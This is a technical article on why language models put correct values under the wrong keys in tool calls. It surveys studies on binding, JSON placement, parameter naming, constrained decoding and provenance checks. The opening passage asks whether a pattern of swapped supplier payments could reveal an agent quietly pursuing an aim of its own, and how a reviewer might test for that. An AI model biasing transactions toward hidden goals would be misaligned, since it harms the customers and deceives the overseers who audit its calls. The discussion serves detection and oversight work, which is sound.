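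An agent with an aim of its own would gain little from moving money between a customer's two accounts, and it would presumably make ordinary slips about as often as a helpful agent does. A transfer with the two accounts swapped is therefore about equally likely to come from either agent, so finding one in a log is very weak evidence about the model's goals.

We also can't infer a model's aim from its training. If a company rewarded a model for every schema-valid call, that wouldn't show that the model is trying to write valid calls and doesn't care whether they are right. Christiano warns against equating a system's incentives with the objective it was optimised for. He points out that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that humans have an incentive to maximise it.

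A pattern of errors is more informative. Imagine an agent that pays invoices and sometimes swaps two suppliers' account numbers, so that each receives the other's payment. If slips were equally likely to favour either supplier, the probability that the same one would come out ahead in all of ten swaps would be 1 in 512. But slips may be uneven, for instance if the model tends to give the larger payment to whichever supplier the request mentions first. A reviewer could test for this by rerunning the requests with the suppliers in the opposite order. If the advantage moves to the other supplier, the cause is probably word order. If it stays with the same supplier, there is more reason to worry, although the model may only be favouring a name it has seen more often.

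## Why models misplace values they have read correctly

To put "savings" under `from_account`, a model has to work out that savings is the account the money comes from and keep that association available until it writes the key. Researchers call this association a binding. If the model looks up the wrong binding, it can make a wrong-key error.

### How a model looks up a bound value

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models lists of people and what each of them loves, then asked about one person. Suppose Tim and tea are the fourth pair in the list, and the question is what Tim loves. The researchers found three mechanisms by which models retrieve the answer:

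- The positional mechanism registers that Tim is in the fourth pair and takes the item from the fourth pair.
- The lexical mechanism uses the name "Tim" to find the pair that contains it, and takes the item from that pair.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the word "tea".

Some questions require the reflexive mechanism. These models pass information only forwards through a text, so in "Tim loves tea" the word "Tim" can't carry information about tea. The lexical mechanism therefore can't answer the question of who loves tea. Instead, "tea" carries a pointer back to "Tim", and the model retrieves and follows that pointer when it reads the question.

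In an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so the answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. To separate them, the researchers wrote prompts in twos, with the pairs rearranged:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

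They ran the model on both prompts. At the last word of the first prompt, they replaced the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) with those from the last word of the second. The model then answered the first prompt using the lookup it had prepared for the second, and its answer showed what that lookup contained. The model would answer "jam" if the lookup contained the position "pair 2", "ale" if it contained the name "Ann", and "pie" if it contained a pointer to "pie". An answer of "tea" would mean that the replacement had no effect.

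With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or the end. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Many of the remaining answers came from the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and others came from groups close to the indicated position. The positional signal is less precise in the middle because the model's activations for those groups are so similar. A simple classifier could use the activations to distinguish the first and last groups, but it confused the middle ones, especially in longer lists.

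Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised this in a formula for the score that the model gives to the item in group *i*:

score(*i*) = w_pos × N(*i*; P, σ²) + w_lex × [*i* = L] + w_ref × [*i* = R]

P, L and R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ depends on where P is in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the score of one group, while the positional mechanism raises the scores of P and its neighbours. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's answer probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A version with only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming every answer was equally likely.

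The 20% comes from an experiment that forces the mechanisms to disagree. In ordinary prompts they agree, so the figure is not an error rate. When the researchers made the positional mechanism point to the same group as one of the other two, the model consistently gave that group's answer.

The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and across ten tasks in the two models tested on all of them. One task used Python dictionaries, which look much like JSON, but none asked for a tool call, so applying the findings to tool arguments is an inference. The blurred signal is also a poor explanation for the exchanged transfer, because the positional mechanism works well when a text has only two or three groups. It fits longer inputs better, such as a list of 20 orders from which an agent has to copy one customer's address. If the blurred signal causes mistakes there, the model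 should take the address from an order close to the right one.

### Right values at the wrong path

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can place values correctly when there is nothing to interpret. In their task, JSONPlacement, a model arranges a shuffled list of flat records into nested JSON. In one version, each record describes an address. Five grouping fields (tenant, order, shipment, package, and sender or recipient) determine where the address belongs, and four content fields (city, street, postcode and contact name) contain the values to copy. The same order number can occur under two tenants, so the model has to use all five grouping fields together. A short program can produce the right answer from the input alone, so a misplaced value can't be the result of an ambiguous request.

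The main test used 24 lists of 48 records each. The table shows how six open-weight models scored on value preservation (values anywhere in the output) and binding accuracy (values at the right path).

| Model | Value preservation | Binding accuracy | Outputs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 86.0% | 53.1% | 0 of 24 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 95.8% | 66.5% | 0 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92.6% | 83.5% | 0 of 24 |
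| Gemma 4 12B | 97.2% | 53.4% | 1 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 20 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 23 of 24 |

Gemma 4 12B lost fewer than 3% of the values but misplaced almost 44%. The gap depends on the size of the task and the shape of the output. With 16 records per list, the 8B to 12B models placed nearly every value they preserved and got between 10 and 20 of the 24 lists entirely right. With 32 records, they still preserved over 91% of values but placed only 74% to 83% correctly. When the 48 records had to go into a two-level hierarchy instead of a five-level one, all six models placed at least 97% of values correctly. Most tool calls are smaller and shallower than any of these outputs, so the rates in the table would greatly overstate the risk for a simple transfer.

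Zhang and colleagues found two types of error. In a record-assignment error, a record is placed in the wrong group, such as a Class 1 student under Class 2. In a hierarchy-realization error, the hierarchy itself is wrong, often because of a misplaced or missing closing bracket. If the model closes a bracket too early, the next groups end up at a higher level. If it fails to close one, the next group ends up inside the previous one.

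Gemma's large gap comes almost entirely from errors in the hierarchy. It wrote 497 of its 1,152 records outside the required structure and only 8 in another record's place. Many of those 497 are invented keys rather than wrong-key errors. Qwen3.5 9B had a smaller gap but wrote no records outside the structure, so its mistakes are better examples of wrong-key errors.

### Records that move whole

When a model misplaced a value, it usually misplaced the rest of the record too. Zhang and colleagues pooled 31,577 misplaced values from four versions of the task and traced each of 25,519 to a single source. Of those, 98.6% had moved together with every other field of their record. If the fields had moved independently, about 0.06 records would have been expected to move whole, but 6,293 did. The models had evidently kept each record's contents together but lost track of where the record belonged.

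The 98.6% is little evidence about exchanges within a record, however, because the researchers counted a value as traceable only if it kept its own field name. A street written under `contact_name` would be untraceable. Such exchanges seem to have been rare, since in another of their analyses only 39 of 21,096 records appeared in part, with some fields missing or elsewhere. This may be because the content fields have the same names in the input as in the output, so the model can copy each key along with its value. Someone who types "Move $200 from savings to checking" doesn't supply the keys, so the model has to match each account to a parameter name itself.

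When a record was missing from the output, another had often taken its place (91% of the time for Qwen3.5 9B and 49% for Gemma 4 12B). The record in the wrong place usually differed from the missing one by a single identifier, for instance the same order and package under a different tenant. This was true in 86% of cases for Qwen and 91% for Gemma, compared with about 12% for records picked at random.

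How close records were in the input made little difference. Qwen put a record in the place of another within three rows of it 251 times, compared with 318 expected by chance, and Gemma did so 156 times, compared with 152 expected. These errors look more like a failure to distinguish records with similar identifiers than the positional confusion that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, which should have affected nearby records more often than chance. When Zhang and colleagues made the identifiers unique, the number of records in another record's place fell from 111 to 8 for Qwen and from 91 to 36 for Ministral. Few outputs became entirely correct, though, because the models still left out some records and put others outside the structure.

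A record's position in the input affected whether the models left it out. Records in the first fifth were 4.3 times as likely as the rest to be missing from Qwen's output, and 2.9 times as likely to be missing from Gemma's.

Telling the models to read each record's full set of identifiers and check its path before answering raised binding accuracy by only about 3 percentage points for both Qwen and Gemma, compared with a general instruction to check the output. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

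### Two changes that corrected the placement

From these patterns Zhang and colleagues derived two remedies, one for each type of error. The first was to sort the input records into the order in which they should appear in the output. With a shuffled list, the model has to search for the members of each group while it is writing, and sorting removes the search. The second was to replace the nested output with a flat one, in which the key for each record is its full path. For the student records it would look like this:

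```json
{
  "/classes/1/students/7": {"name": "Dana", "grade": "B"},
  "/classes/2/students/3": {"name": "Omar", "grade": "A"}
}
```

The model still has to work out each path, but it no longer has to keep several levels of brackets open. An ordinary program can then build the nested version.

The researchers predicted that sorting would reduce assignment errors, that full paths would reduce hierarchy errors, and that the two together would work best. They then generated 48 new test lists, half with a second five-level structure, and tested three models on them. The table shows how many outputs were entirely correct.

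| Model | Neither change | Sorted input | Full paths | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0 of 48 | 47 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3 of 48 | 10 of 48 | 13 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0 of 48 | 19 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

The error counts fit the predictions well. Across the three models, sorting cut the number of records in another record's place from 611 to 6, but the number outside the structure rose from 756 to 1,704. Full paths cut the number outside the structure to 25 but left 530 records in another record's place. Full paths also make the output longer, and 18 of the 144 outputs hit the length limit before they were complete. The researchers left those 18 out of the error counts, so the counts for full paths are a little low.

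Another test supports the explanation for the sorting errors. The researchers sorted lists and then shuffled the records only within blocks of eight, so the model had a shorter distance to search. Qwen3.5 9B got 10 of 24 lists right this way, compared with 0 when the records were fully shuffled and 24 when they were left sorted.

Larger models made the same kinds of mistake less often. Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B each wrote 72 lists of 48, 64 or 96 records and got 60 and 56 entirely right, respectively. Their failures came from a few records that were missing or in another record's place, and sorting the input corrected all of them. Neither model made hierarchy errors that full paths could prevent, and Qwen's score fell from 60 to 53 when it used full paths.

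The researchers also used real data, including 48 tasks built from records of atoms in proteins. Ministral preserved 99.9% of the values in those tasks but placed only 22.0% correctly. The instructions called for each atom's name as its key, but Ministral often used the atom's serial number instead. Each record contains two plausible identifiers and only one is right, which is close to the difficulty a model faces with a badly named tool parameter. Sorting the input raised Ministral's score from 7 to 45 correct outputs, and both changes together raised it to 48. The explanation of why sorting helps is probably incomplete, because it isn't obvious why sorting would help a model choose between a name and a number.

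Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. JSONPlacement supplies complete records and explicit rules, so it doesn't measure how many errors in ordinary data extraction come from misplacement. A developer can sort records only once the grouping fields are known, which rules out sorting when the model must first infer those fields from prose. The real data came from two sources, and the researchers tested both changes together on only one of them. Using full paths changes the output's length, brackets and repetition together, so the experiment can't isolate which of these helps. The results describe the models' behaviour but don't identify a mechanism inside them. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen and Gemma models, and that reasoning might have caught some of the errors.

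### Similar keys in a tool's results

JSONPlacement has clear keys and explicit rules, but agents often have to work without either. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about JSON returned by real web services, on subjects such as hotel rooms, flight seats and company filings. The JSON responses averaged between 24,000 and 74,000 characters, depending on the service.

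They then examined 50 wrong answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B by hand. In some, the model had chosen the right key in the wrong record, for instance by giving the floor area of a different type of hotel room. Others involved keys with similar meanings. The hotel service's results contained `name`, `room_name` and `name_without_policy`, which a model could reasonably confuse when retrieving a room's name.

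These are mistakes in reading JSON, but they can cause mistakes in the JSON an agent writes. If the agent takes the value of `name` when the next tool needs the value of `room_name`, its call will contain a real value from the right result under the wrong key.

Kate and colleagues found that long results made the models less accurate. As the JSON grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large, the most affected model. The models also did better when the answer was near the end of the result. There was no clear relationship between how deeply an answer was nested and how often the models got it right, so depth was less of a problem than JSONPlacement might suggest. When the researchers cut each result down to the parts needed for the answer, accuracy rose by 8 to 38 percentage points. They could do this only because they already knew the answers,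 so the gain is an upper limit. Tool developers still have a reason to leave out unneeded fields, especially near-duplicates of the fields an agent will need.

### Parameters with unfamiliar names

A model learns from its training data that certain kinds of tools tend to have certain parameters. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested tools that depart from this pattern. In a currency tool, for example, they renamed `from_currency` to `source_unit` and `to_currency` to `target_unit` but left the descriptions accurate. They counted calls that went to the right tool but contained an invented key or a wrong value. Renaming raised the share of such calls from 12.4% to 26.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 11.6% to 28.4% for Qwen3.5 9B.

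To measure the habit itself, they gave six models the names of tools without their schemas and had them write each call ten times. The more often a model used the same keys, the stronger its habit. The researchers divided 300 requests into five groups by the strength of the habit, then gave the models tools whose parameter names or types conflicted with it. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| | Weakest habit | Strongest habit |
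|---|---|---|
| Calls with an invented key | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Calls with a wrong value under a valid key | 7.8% | 16.2% |

When the tools matched the habit, both rates stayed at or below 5%, however strong the habit was. So unfamiliar parameters mainly lead a model to write the key it habitually uses. They also seem to increase the number of wrong values under real keys, which is where an exchange would appear. Qi and colleagues don't report how many of those values belonged under another key, and the count would also include right values in the wrong format.

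*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) describes another test on Qwen3.5 9B, with similar results. The researchers changed tools as developers do after release, by renaming and reordering parameters, leaving outdated examples in descriptions, and adding similar tools to the list. The changes broke 67 calls that the model had previously written correctly. Of the new calls, 65 were invalid or incomplete and only two were valid but wrong. The added tools caused most of the failures, at least on the benchmark where the researchers tested each change separately.

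The model failed 169 requests, including those it had already failed before the changes. In 33 of these, its call was valid but wrong. Swapping two values of the same type leaves a call valid, so any such swaps must be among those 33. Changing a tool's interface therefore seems to cause mostly invalid calls, and more of the valid but wrong ones may come from requests the model finds difficult anyway.

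Parameter names also affect which tool a model chooses. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models chose between two email tools that differed only in the name of one parameter. When one tool used `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models picked it between 1% and 10% of the time. When it used `receiver`, they picked it between 35% and 51% of the time. A key ending in `_id` suggests that the tool expects an identifier, which an email address doesn't fit well. The experiment shows that models take a key's name as evidence of what belongs under it, though it didn't test where they put their values.

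If unfamiliar names cause errors, familiar ones should prevent some of them. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes PA-Tool, a method that renames the parts of a tool's schema to suit what a model learned in training. The paper reports that this improves the model's performance. The new names needn't be harder for people to understand. In a blind comparison, annotators preferred PA-Tool's name in over half of their responses and the original in about 10%. They disliked some changes that made a name vaguer, such as `compare_options` in place of `ProductComparison`. For a transfer tool, an unfamiliar name that makes the direction of payment clear would be better than a vague familiar one.

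### Exchanged descriptions

A developer might expect a model to swap two values if the descriptions of their parameters are swapped. Xiong and colleagues tested this in their study of "butterfly effects", or how one bad parameter can affect a chain of tool calls. They began with 600 runs for each of four models and used the original correct behaviour as the reference. They then repeated the runs with 15 kinds of change, for a total of 9,000 altered runs per model: six to the tool's documentation, four to the user's request and five to the results that tools returned.

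The table gives the share of runs with "task deviation", their category for values that depart from what the task requires.

| Change | GPT-3.5-Turbo | ToolLLaMA-v2 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys in tool results rewritten in camel case | 19.0% | 0.7% | 20.2% | 6.8% |
| Descriptions of two parameters exchanged | 21.5% | 6.5% | 19.0% | 8.2% |
| Order of parameter descriptions changed | 20.7% | 13.8% | 19.0% | 9.8% |
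| Descriptions taken from unrelated tools | 27.8% | 18.7% | 26.0% | 11.7% |
| Wrong data types in the documentation | 46.0% | 37.8% | 49.0% | 14.2% |
| First parameter's value removed from the request | 58.2% | 55.2% | 51.3% | 41.7% |

Xiong and colleagues don't give rates for unaltered runs alongside these. The first row can serve as a rough baseline because changing `room_name` to `roomName` in a tool's results shouldn't confuse a model much. Compared with this baseline, exchanging two descriptions made a clear difference only for ToolLLaMA-v2, a model trained specifically to use tools. For the other three models, the rate differed by at most 2.5 percentage points, and for GPT-4o-mini it was slightly lower.

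The models probably relied on the parameters' names when the descriptions contradicted them. A parameter called `origin` still looks like the place where a journey starts, even if its description says otherwise. In many tools the values would also prevent a swap, since few models would put a search phrase under `region`. The values wouldn't prevent a swap between the two accounts in a transfer, and if the parameters had vague names like `account_1` and `account_2`, the model would have only the descriptions to go by. The effect may therefore be much larger than the average on tools where values are easiest to swap.

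Removing information from the request hurt performance far more than swapping descriptions. When the first value was missing, the models often made one up. Task deviation covers any such departure from the reference, so the table doesn't show how many of the values the models had moved from another key.

The results also seem to conflict with those of Kate and colleagues. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the keys in tool results with meaningless names such as `Object_1`, task deviation stayed within about 3 points of the camel-case row for every model. Length may explain the difference. Xiong and colleagues capped each tool result at a setting of 1,024, while those in the other study ran to tens of thousands of characters. In a short result, a model can often recognise a city or a date without its key, though it would have more trouble telling two cities apart.

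### Evidence from newer models

The four models that Xiong and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and current models make fewer errors of most kinds. Qi and colleagues and Chattopadhyay and colleagues have more recently tested the effect of renaming parameters, but neither group swapped the descriptions of two parameters, so their experiments only partly replicate Xiong's.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) reports the effects of 67 changes to the tools available to Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a tool's description was the smallest type of edit and did the most harm, while adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered the success rate by only about five points. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found almost the opposite for Qwen3.5 9B, where additional tools did most of the damage. The two studies used different tasks and models, and Hunyuan-3-High had solved only 16 of the 25 original tasks,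 so neither ranking is likely to hold for every agent.

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models on 15,456 altered tasks and treated argument binding as a separate stage at which a call can fail. Changes to the results that tools returned caused the most trouble, although they had caused the least in the older study by Xiong and colleagues. But the newer test included misleading candidates and conflicting evidence, while the older one mostly changed key names and formatting. A model may easily handle a renamed key and still choose badly between two plausible values.

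Zheng and colleagues also warn against inferring the cause of an error from its final form. An agent that picks the wrong tool often supplies the wrong arguments too, which would look like a binding failure in a log of the arguments alone. Their scoring program traces each error back to the earliest stage at which the call went wrong.

A developer could easily test this on a current model by exchanging the descriptions of `from_account` and `to_account` in the transfer tool. They would then send the model a few hundred requests that state which account to transfer from and which to transfer to. Next, they could rename the keys to `account_1` and `account_2` and repeat the test, first with the correct descriptions and then with the exchanged ones. If the model swaps the accounts only when the key names are vague, it is using the descriptions as a fallback. If it also swaps them under the original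 names, it is following the descriptions even when the names contradict them.

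## Why a valid schema does not guarantee the right key

A developer who turns on strict mode can be fairly sure that the model's calls will match their schemas. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its version, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, reports that a GPT-4o model with the feature scored 100% in tests on complex schemas, while an older GPT-4 model scored less than 40%. A transfer call with the sending and receiving accounts swapped would also match its schema, so such a test would count it as a success.

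### Constrained decoding step by step

Strict modes use constrained decoding, which limits the tokens a model can choose while it writes. The decoding engine first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. The developer Simon Willison quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who explained that this step slows the first request with a new schema.

JSON objects can contain other objects to any depth, so a general JSON grammar needs rules that refer to themselves. *XGrammar* (2024) describes how a pushdown automaton, which keeps a stack of the open levels, can handle such rules. A particular schema limits the nesting, and *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) points out that a simpler machine without a stack is then enough. The engine in *XGrammar-2* (2026) compiles most schemas within a millisecond.

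The next four steps repeat for every token:

1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. The engine masks (blocks) every token that could not lead to a valid object, given the text so far.
3. The engine renormalises the remaining probabilities, scaling them up so that they add up to 1 again.
4. The sampler picks one of the remaining tokens.

Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, writes the masking and renormalising as one formula:

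q(v) = p(v) ÷ Z if token v is legal, and 0 if it is not

Here p(v) is the probability the model gave to v, and Z is the total probability of all the legal tokens.

In the transfer, the model chooses the first account when the text so far is:

```json
{"from_account": "
```

Only `savings` and `checking` are legal here. Suppose that each is a single token and that the model leans only slightly towards the right one:

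| Next token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| `savings` | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| `checking` | 0.36 | 0.375 |
| Anything else | 0.04 | 0 |

The engine divides both names' probabilities by the same Z, so the odds stay at 5 to 3. If the sampler draws at random from these probabilities, the chance of the wrong account rises from 36% to 37.5%. The mask would be the same for the opposite request, "Move $200 from checking to savings", because the engine builds it from the schema and the text of the call, without using the customer's message.

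Constrained decoding can also hide a model's uncertainty. Given the request "Move $200 between my accounts", an unconstrained model might write "unspecified" under `from_account`. A validator would reject that value, and the error might lead the agent to ask the customer which account to use. Under constrained decoding, the model has to name an account, so the harness receives a valid guess instead of an error.

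### Which schema changes help

A tighter schema can prevent some wrong-key errors. If an agent swaps the values of two keys, the call is schema-valid only if each key permits the other's value. A developer can therefore block a swap by giving the two keys different types, formats or permitted values.

| Schema | Exchange it blocks | Exchange it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| `amount` is a number and each account key lists its permitted names | An account name and the amount | The two accounts |
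| `from_account` must start with `acc_`, and `payee` must be an international account number | The customer's account and the payee's | Two payees in a batch of payments |
| `origin` lists only American airports and `destination` only French ones | New York and Paris | The dates of the outward and return flights |

Types alone can miss a value under the wrong key, because a model can write the number 200 as the string "200", and a key that accepts any string would accept it. The account keys therefore need a list or a pattern as well. The airport lists prevent a reversed search, but they also prevent a traveller in Paris from searching for a flight to New York.

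No schema can detect swapped values in two fields of the same kind if users may legitimately want either arrangement. Some customers move money from savings to checking and others from checking to savings, so a useful schema has to accept both calls. If an agent reverses the accounts a customer asked for, the call is still valid. The same limit applies to any rule that examines only the call, however complex the rule is.

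One such rule could make matters worse. A developer might require the two accounts to differ, to prevent transfers from checking to itself. Suppose the model wrongly writes "checking" under `from_account` and is about to write "checking", correctly, under `to_account`. The bank's software would probably reject that call. But if the engine enforces the rule while the model is writing, "savings" is the only legal value left for `to_account`. The two accounts are then swapped, and the bank will move the money in the wrong direction.

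### How much enforcement improves the values

Experiments on tool calls mostly bear this out. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested three small models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard with and without schema enforcement:

| Model | Valid format, free | Valid format, enforced | Correct call, free | Correct call, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
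| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |

Llama and Mistral already wrote valid calls, and schema enforcement did not help with the 45% that were wrong. Qwen gained 5.5 points. Verma thinks this gain is consistent with enforcement fixing the format of calls that were otherwise right, but he doesn't report the item-by-item changes that would show whether it did.

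Checking calls after the model has written them has a similar limit. Khairallah and Zubiaga (2026), in *QMUL_AK at AISA-ArabicFC*, trained a model to turn Arabic requests into tool calls, then removed anything from its output that the schema didn't permit. This changed one of 545 outputs. The system chose the right function in all but one case, but 54 of the 500 calls with arguments had at least one argument error. The schema check corrected none of these.

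The largest comparison, *The Structured Output Benchmark* (April 2026), tested 21 models on extracting information from Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. One task gives a model text stating that Hal Ashby was an American film director and Ciro Ippolito is an Italian one. The model must fill in a record for each director and answer whether they share a nationality. It could put each nationality in the other director's record and still satisfy the schema and correctly answer "no".

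The benchmark's main measure would penalise that exchange:

value accuracy = number of paths where M(p) = R(p) ÷ number of paths in R

As before, R is the map of the reference and M is the map of the model's output. An output that fails its schema scores zero. The transfer with its accounts swapped would score one third by this formula.

Across the leaderboard, value accuracy was roughly 15 to 25 percentage points lower than the share of outputs that satisfied the schema. GPT-5.4, for example, satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time but got 79.8% of values right. The gap was much wider for meeting transcripts, where no model got more than 23.7% of values right even though most produced valid output at least 80% of the time.

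These results come from giving the model the schema in its prompt. The researchers also ran three models on the 115 transcripts with the provider enforcing the schema:

| Model | Valid output, free | Valid output, enforced | Value accuracy, free | Value accuracy, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
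| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Value accuracy changed by between -0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Even this overstates the effect on the values themselves, because an invalid output scores zero and its score rises when it becomes valid. Dividing each value accuracy by the share of valid outputs gives the approximate accuracy of the valid ones, which went from 27.6% to 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 24.6% to 24.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 20.7% to 21.4% for GPT-5.4.

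Oddly, enforcement made GPT-5.4's output valid less often, and the researchers don't explain why. The 2,048-token limit may be partly responsible, since an object cut off before its last bracket is invalid regardless of how the model chose its tokens.

The gap of 15 to 25 points doesn't measure how often models use a wrong key, because none of the benchmark's five error types (unparseable output, schema violations, wrong values, missing paths and wrong types) is specific to that mistake. A misplaced value would normally count as wrong, just as a misread one would. Exact matching also exaggerates the gap, since a model gets no credit for writing "United States" instead of "American" or for leaving the prefix "ISBN:" off an otherwise correct number. The researchers switched off reasoning wherever they could, which may have lowered the scores further. They work for JigsawStack, which sells the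 sixth-ranked model, Interfaze-Beta, but the comparison between validity and accuracy doesn't depend on that model's rank.

### Errors that enforcement does fix

Small models benefit more from schema enforcement because they often get the form wrong. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks each. Without enforcement, the share of schema-valid outputs ranged from 78.6% to 100% across the models. Enforcement made every output valid. The average content score also rose, from 0.77 to 0.99 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

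On a task to extract data from a receipt, two models wrote prices as strings, such as "4.98" or "$4.98", and scored zero. When the engine's mask allowed only numbers, both scored full marks. They had already read the prices correctly, so the mask only changed the format.

Another task required two calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote only the search call. Enforcing the schema didn't change this, because the schema required at least one call but didn't specify which. The model scored 0.2 out of 1 on this task, which accounts for all of the 5.7 points it was still missing under the better of the two engines Chavan tested.

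Chavan scores tool calls by giving half the marks for choosing the right function and half for including the required parameters, without checking whether their values are correct. One model received full marks for an email whose body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A transfer with its two accounts swapped would also get full marks, so Chavan's "semantic" gap doesn't include wrong-key errors in tool calls.

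Enforcing a schema can also do harm. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a small model may need to write out its intermediate steps, and that a rigid schema can push those steps into fields meant for software, resulting in a "wrong answer, valid schema". The measurements are mixed. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple prompt asking for JSON with constrained decoding alone on arithmetic problems. With constrained decoding, the share of answers that were both correct and valid fell from 74.3% to 32.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B but rose from 44.4% to 52.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts also differed, so constrained decoding may not account for the whole difference.

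### The wording of a key

The key's name can steer the model toward "savings", because the model generates the name before the value. The mask can't do this. Le tested how much a name matters by changing only one key in a schema for arithmetic problems. The key was `steps` in one version and a full instruction in the other, "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". Constrained decoding forced the model to write the chosen key.

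The new name raised accuracy from 81.3% to 89.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and lowered it from 60.5% to 48.5% for Llama 3.2 3B. In both cases the schema in the prompt still used the old name, so the model had to write a key that wasn't in its prompt. When Le changed the name in both the prompt and the enforced schema, Llama's accuracy rose to 68.5%. That pattern didn't hold for every model, but a developer has little to gain from letting the schema in the prompt differ from the one the engine enforces. On a second, harder set of problems, many of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

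Le also derives a condition under which a better key name is certain to keep its advantage after masking. The name must raise the expected score, before masking, by more than B₁ + B₀. There is one B for each name:

B = √(D ÷ 2)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the mask shifts the probabilities of the value. For a single masked choice, D is -ln Z. In the transfer example Z is 0.96, so B is about 0.14. If both names had the same Z, the better one would need an advantage of about 29 percentage points to meet the condition. Smaller advantages may well survive too, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a mask that removes only 4% of the probability can't change much.

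These maths problems had one answer each, so no two values could be swapped between keys. The results still suggest that renaming a vague key is worth testing, even in strict mode.

### Invented keys in newer Claude models

By contrast, a validator can catch invented keys. In *Better Models*, a July post on his blog, Armin Ronacher (2026) describes a fault he found in Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 but not in the company's older models. In Pi, the harness he was using, the file-editing tool takes two keys for each edit, `oldText` for the text to replace and `newText` for its replacement. The newer models often added a third key that isn't in the schema, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` or `in_file`.

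In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the two real values were correct to the byte, but Pi rejected the calls and had the model retry. A fresh request to edit a file didn't reproduce the fault, but when Ronacher continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate, and strict mode eliminated the failures.

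Ronacher suspects the cause is training in a harness like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code's edit tool has a simpler schema, and the software silently removes unknown keys and accepts several alternative names for real ones. A model trained this way could add a stray key and still complete the task. He presents this as a hypothesis because Anthropic doesn't publish the details of its training.

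Silently removing `requireUnique` is safe because Pi's tool doesn't need it, but removing an invented key can be dangerous when it contains something the user asked for. If a model writes the start date of a monthly transfer under `begin_date` instead of `start_date`, and the harness drops the unknown key, the first payment might go out today. Strict mode prevents the model from writing `begin_date`, but the model could then put the date under `end_date` instead of `start_date`.

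If an agent swapped the values of `oldText` and `newText`, the call would still satisfy Pi's schema, since both are strings. The tool would usually return an error anyway, because it would search the file for text that isn't there yet. A similar swap in a bank transfer would be much less likely to cause an error.

### Tracing each argument to its source

To catch an exchange before it runs, a program has to compare the call with what the user asked for. The validator in *Gecko* (2026) first applies the schema's rules and can then have a language model check the arguments against the schema's descriptions. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, go further and require evidence for each argument. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, intercepts calls that would change something outside the agent, such as payments and emails, and uses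 a language model to check them in three stages:

1. The tool must suit the step that the agent is trying to complete.
2. Each value must have a source in the user's request or in an earlier tool result, and the arguments together must accomplish the step.
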